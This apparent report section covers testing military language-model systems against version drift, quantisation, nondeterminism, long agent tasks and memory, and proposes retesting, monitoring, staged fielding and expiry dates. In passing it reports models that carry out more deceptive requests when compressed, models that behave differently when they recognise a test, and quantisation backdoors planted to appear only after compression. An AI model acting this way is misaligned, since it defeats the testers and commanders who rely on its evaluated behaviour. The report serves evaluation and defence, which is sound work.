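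Mitra's study also shows why a red team can't rely on replaying its old attacks. Attacks developed against one generation of Gemma succeeded against the others only 1.4 to 7.9 percent of the time, so a new version can look safe until someone searches for attacks on it specifically.

A buyer may not know that the model has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none of eight in June, although the model's name contained a fixed date. An unannounced update is a plausible explanation, but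 the researchers inferred it from the results. A force that keeps its own copy of the parameters doesn't have this problem.

### Compressing a model to fit a vehicle

Quantisation means storing each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a 10-billion-parameter model from 20 gigabytes to 5, but it also rounds the parameters, because 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values.

Suppose a tiny truck detector multiplies three inputs, each equal to 1, by parameters of 0.34, −0.26 and −0.06, then adds the results. It reports a truck if the total is above zero, and here the total is 0.02. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits allows only 16 values. If these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, the parameters become 0.3, −0.3 and −0.1, the total falls to −0.1, and the detector misses the truck. With 8 bits, there are 256 values about 0.006 apart over the same range, so the three rounding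 errors add up to at most 0.009 and the detector still reports the truck. Rounding mainly changes answers that were already close to the threshold, which in combat may include those for trucks under nets or in smoke.

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, compressed a version of Qwen with 4 billion parameters and tested it on several kinds of task:

| Measure | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
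|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions answered correctly | 71.6% | 71.9% | 67.3% |
| Explicit instructions followed | 83.3% | 80.3% | 82.3% |
| Ordinary users' requests handled well | 66.0% | 62.7% | 57.7% |
| Deceptive requests carried out | 42.7% | 47.0% | 53.7% |
| Harmful requests carried out | 14.7% | 13.3% | 19.0% |

At 8 bits the model changed little. At 4 bits it followed explicit instructions about as well as before, but deception rose by 11 points. The researchers used 300 requests for each of the last four measures, so that rise is unlikely to be luck, though the 4-point rise for harmful requests could be. A tester who checked only whether the compressed model followed instructions would have missed the rise in deception.

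A smaller Qwen model, with 1.7 billion parameters, did much worse at 4 bits. The share of programming problems it solved fell from 41 to 9 percent. It appeared to carry out 78 percent of harmful requests, up from 57 percent, but 42 percent of its answers were full of repetition, so many of them were probably useless to an attacker.

Agnihotri and colleagues also looked for a piece of text that would make the compressed 4-billion-parameter model obey harmful requests while the full model refused them. With the text added, the compressed model's compliance rose from 44 to 46 percent of the test requests, while the full model's fell from 36 to 33 percent. The effect is modest, but a red team working only on the full model would have recorded the text as making the model slightly safer.

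Compression can make a model more or less robust to attack. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) compared 12 code-writing models before and after quantisation, a form of compression. Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters often became more robust, while those above 7 billion tended to be more robust in their original form. Testers therefore can't estimate a compressed model's robustness by subtracting a standard amount from the full model's score. An opponent can also prepare a model that behaves normally at full precision but misbehaves once compressed, as Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*. For a drone, the tests that matter are those of the compressed model running on the drone's own processor.

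### Different answers to the same question

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random. Testers can make it always choose the most likely token, but its answers may still vary. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

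The order in which a processor adds numbers can change because a server handles several users' requests together. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which draws on work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, the size of this batch can affect how the additions are grouped. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the resulting variation is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs, even though the model always picked the most likely token. A model tested on a quiet server may therefore answer differently on a busy one during a battle.

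Testers have to repeat a test to tell a real change from this variation. The rule of thumb from designed experiments gives the number of runs needed for each version, where *s* is the standard deviation of the score between runs and *d* is the change to detect:

n ≈ 16 × s² / d²

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. At the median deviation, testers need 9 runs to detect a 2-point change and 36 to detect a 1-point change.

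Estimating the spread takes more runs than many testers make. The typical relative error in *s* is about 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is 35 percent after 5 runs and 10 percent after 51. In *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026), a model rated a single photograph 5,000 times, and about 50 runs were also enough for a stable average.

An agent's average score can stay steady while its results on individual tasks change from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times on 32 tasks. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but the agent passed 16 of the tasks in some runs and failed them in others. If an agent fails a task an average of once in 20 runs, five runs will miss the failure 77 percent of the time, and testers need 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Similarly, *Jailbreak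 Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that nearly one in five hostile prompts received both the lowest and highest possible scores within ten attempts.

This variation also makes unannounced updates hard to prove. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed every test with one model and failed a security test the next day. The researchers suspect a change at the supplier, but one run per day can't rule out chance.

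### Fifty steps and a memory

Suppose an agent plans a resupply convoy in 50 steps, such as reading a report, checking the fuel and looking up a bridge. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of an entirely correct plan is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61 percent

To reach 95 percent, it would need to get about 99.9 percent of its steps right. The figure changes a great deal if the agent can correct errors or if the errors are linked:

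| Assumption | Chance of a correct plan |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, no correction | 61% |
| The agent repairs four errors in five | 90% |
| It also spoils one correct step in 200 while checking | 71% |
| All errors fall on one mission in ten | 90% |
| Reliability drops to 97 percent for the last 25 steps | 36% |

Error correction helps only if the agent rarely "corrects" something that was right. Errors that occur together can raise or lower the share of missions that succeed. If the agent still averages 99 percent accuracy per step but all its errors fall on one mission in ten, perhaps because the radio link is jammed, the other nine missions succeed and the jammed one nearly always fails. But an opponent who can jam the link on every mission can make nearly every mission fail.

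The last row describes an agent whose work gets worse as its record of earlier steps grows longer and less accurate. Richard and colleagues report that agents in long tasks usually fail because small mistakes accumulate, not because of one wrong answer. Testers will miss this if they check each step separately and start each one from correct information.

Linked errors also reduce the amount of evidence a test provides. If 20 missions of 50 steps produce no error, testers might count 1,000 successful trials and rule out a failure rate above 0.3 percent per step. But if success depends largely on the conditions of each mission, they have only 20 trials and can only rule out a failure rate above 14 percent per mission.

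Many agents also keep a memory from one task to the next. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains a picture of the battle as the officers on watch change. It passes on its own guesses and the observations without marking which is which. The software version hasn't changed, so no rule calls for a new test. Wiping the memory would restore the tested condition but remove the picture the next officer needs. Testers can measure the memory's effect by copying the memory after a month in service and running the same tasks with the copy and with an empty memory.

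### What the remedies can do, and what they cost

Retesting after every change is the obvious remedy. O’Brien recommends it because small changes to a system can noticeably alter its performance. *RADE* (2026) proposes testing each update on a fixed set of requests and a fresh one, and measuring

D = share of requests for which the two versions choose different outcomes

D is the percentage of requests on which the tested version and the new one give different types of response, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. If D is 2 percent on 1,000 requests, someone has to examine 20 of them. A request that both versions answer doesn't add to D, even if only the new version's answer is wrong, so testers also have to score the answers.

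Retesting one model for one use takes a manageable amount of work. If testers ask 400 questions nine times each and spend a minute scoring each answer, scoring takes 60 hours, or about a week and a half for one person. A red team of three working for two weeks adds six person-weeks, for a total of about 7.5. The Pentagon's eight vendors might release 32 new models a year, which would take 240 person-weeks to test, or about five full-time testers. But a model that passes as a translator still has to be tested as a planner. Testing each model for ten uses would take about 50 testers, more than the 45 civilian posts in the Pentagon's testing office in September 2025. These rough assumptions suggest that a shortage of staff is a greater obstacle than the length of a single retest.

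A security authorisation takes far longer than a retest, at 12 to 18 months, so a supplier with a new version every three months would release four to six before officials had approved the first. An authorisation covers the safety of the network, while a retest checks the quality of the model's answers. A two-week retest would fit within the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models, but a full authorisation for each version would not. Congress has written into law both continuous authorisation and reciprocity, under which one service accepts another's approval. War on the Rocks calls reciprocity largely aspirational so far.

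Monitoring in service can catch unannounced changes. If a model normally refuses 5 percent of requests, about 10 refusals are expected in every 200, and 20 or more would be a reasonable trigger for an alarm. If the true rate doubles, the alarm has about an even chance of going off in each batch of 200. Monitoring also helps because some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good result, even on a retest, may not describe their behaviour in service.

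A monitor can count refusals much more easily than wrong targets, because someone first has to discover that a target was wrong. An alarm may also mean that the war has changed rather than the model. Richard and colleagues find that current monitoring is better developed for input data than for the behaviour of agents.

Staged fielding limits the harm while users look for faults. Suppose a force makes 10,000 requests a day and a new version fails badly on one in 1,000. If everyone gets it at once, there are ten bad failures a day. If 5 percent of users get it first, there is one every two days, and testers have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one within six days. The force suffers about three failures in that time instead of 60. This works for faults that arise in ordinary use and that users notice. It may not catch a hidden backdoor, because an opponent who knows of it can wait until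 every unit has the new version.

Expiry dates deal with changes that no one has detected. A force could treat test results as expired after any known change of version, compression or hardware, and after 90 days even if no change is known. This is practical if renewing the results takes two weeks. If renewal took 12 months and began only when the old results expired, the system would be out of use for four fifths of the time, and commanders would waive the rule.

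None of these remedies replaces the others. If a drone carries its own compressed model, a force can freeze the tested version and retest only when it decides to change the model, but it will be using an older model. Monitoring and expiry dates matter much more for a model on a supplier's server, because the supplier can change it without telling the user. An agent with a memory needs them even if nobody changes its software.

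### Data that would show whether they work

No armed force appears to have published figures on how well these remedies work with large models, but they would not be hard to collect. For each update, testers could record the faults they found before fielding and the faults users reported in the next three months. If testers found 40 and users found 10 more, testers caught at most 80 percent of the faults, because there may be others that no one has found yet.

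Exercises could measure directly how well monitoring detects a changed model. Testers would secretly give some units an older or deliberately weakened model. They would record how many swaps the monitors detected, how long detection took, and how many alarms came from units whose model hadn't changed. In the same exercise, testers could give the weakened model to a few units first and see whether those units reported the fault before the others were due to receive it.

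Expiry dates for test results could also be based on data. Testers would repeat old tests after 30, 90 and 180 days on systems with no declared change, and count how many results no longer held. If one result in 50 no longer held after 90 days and one in five after 180, a limit of 90 days would be easy to defend. If almost all still held after 180 days, the force could retest less often and assign the testers to models that nobody had yet examined.
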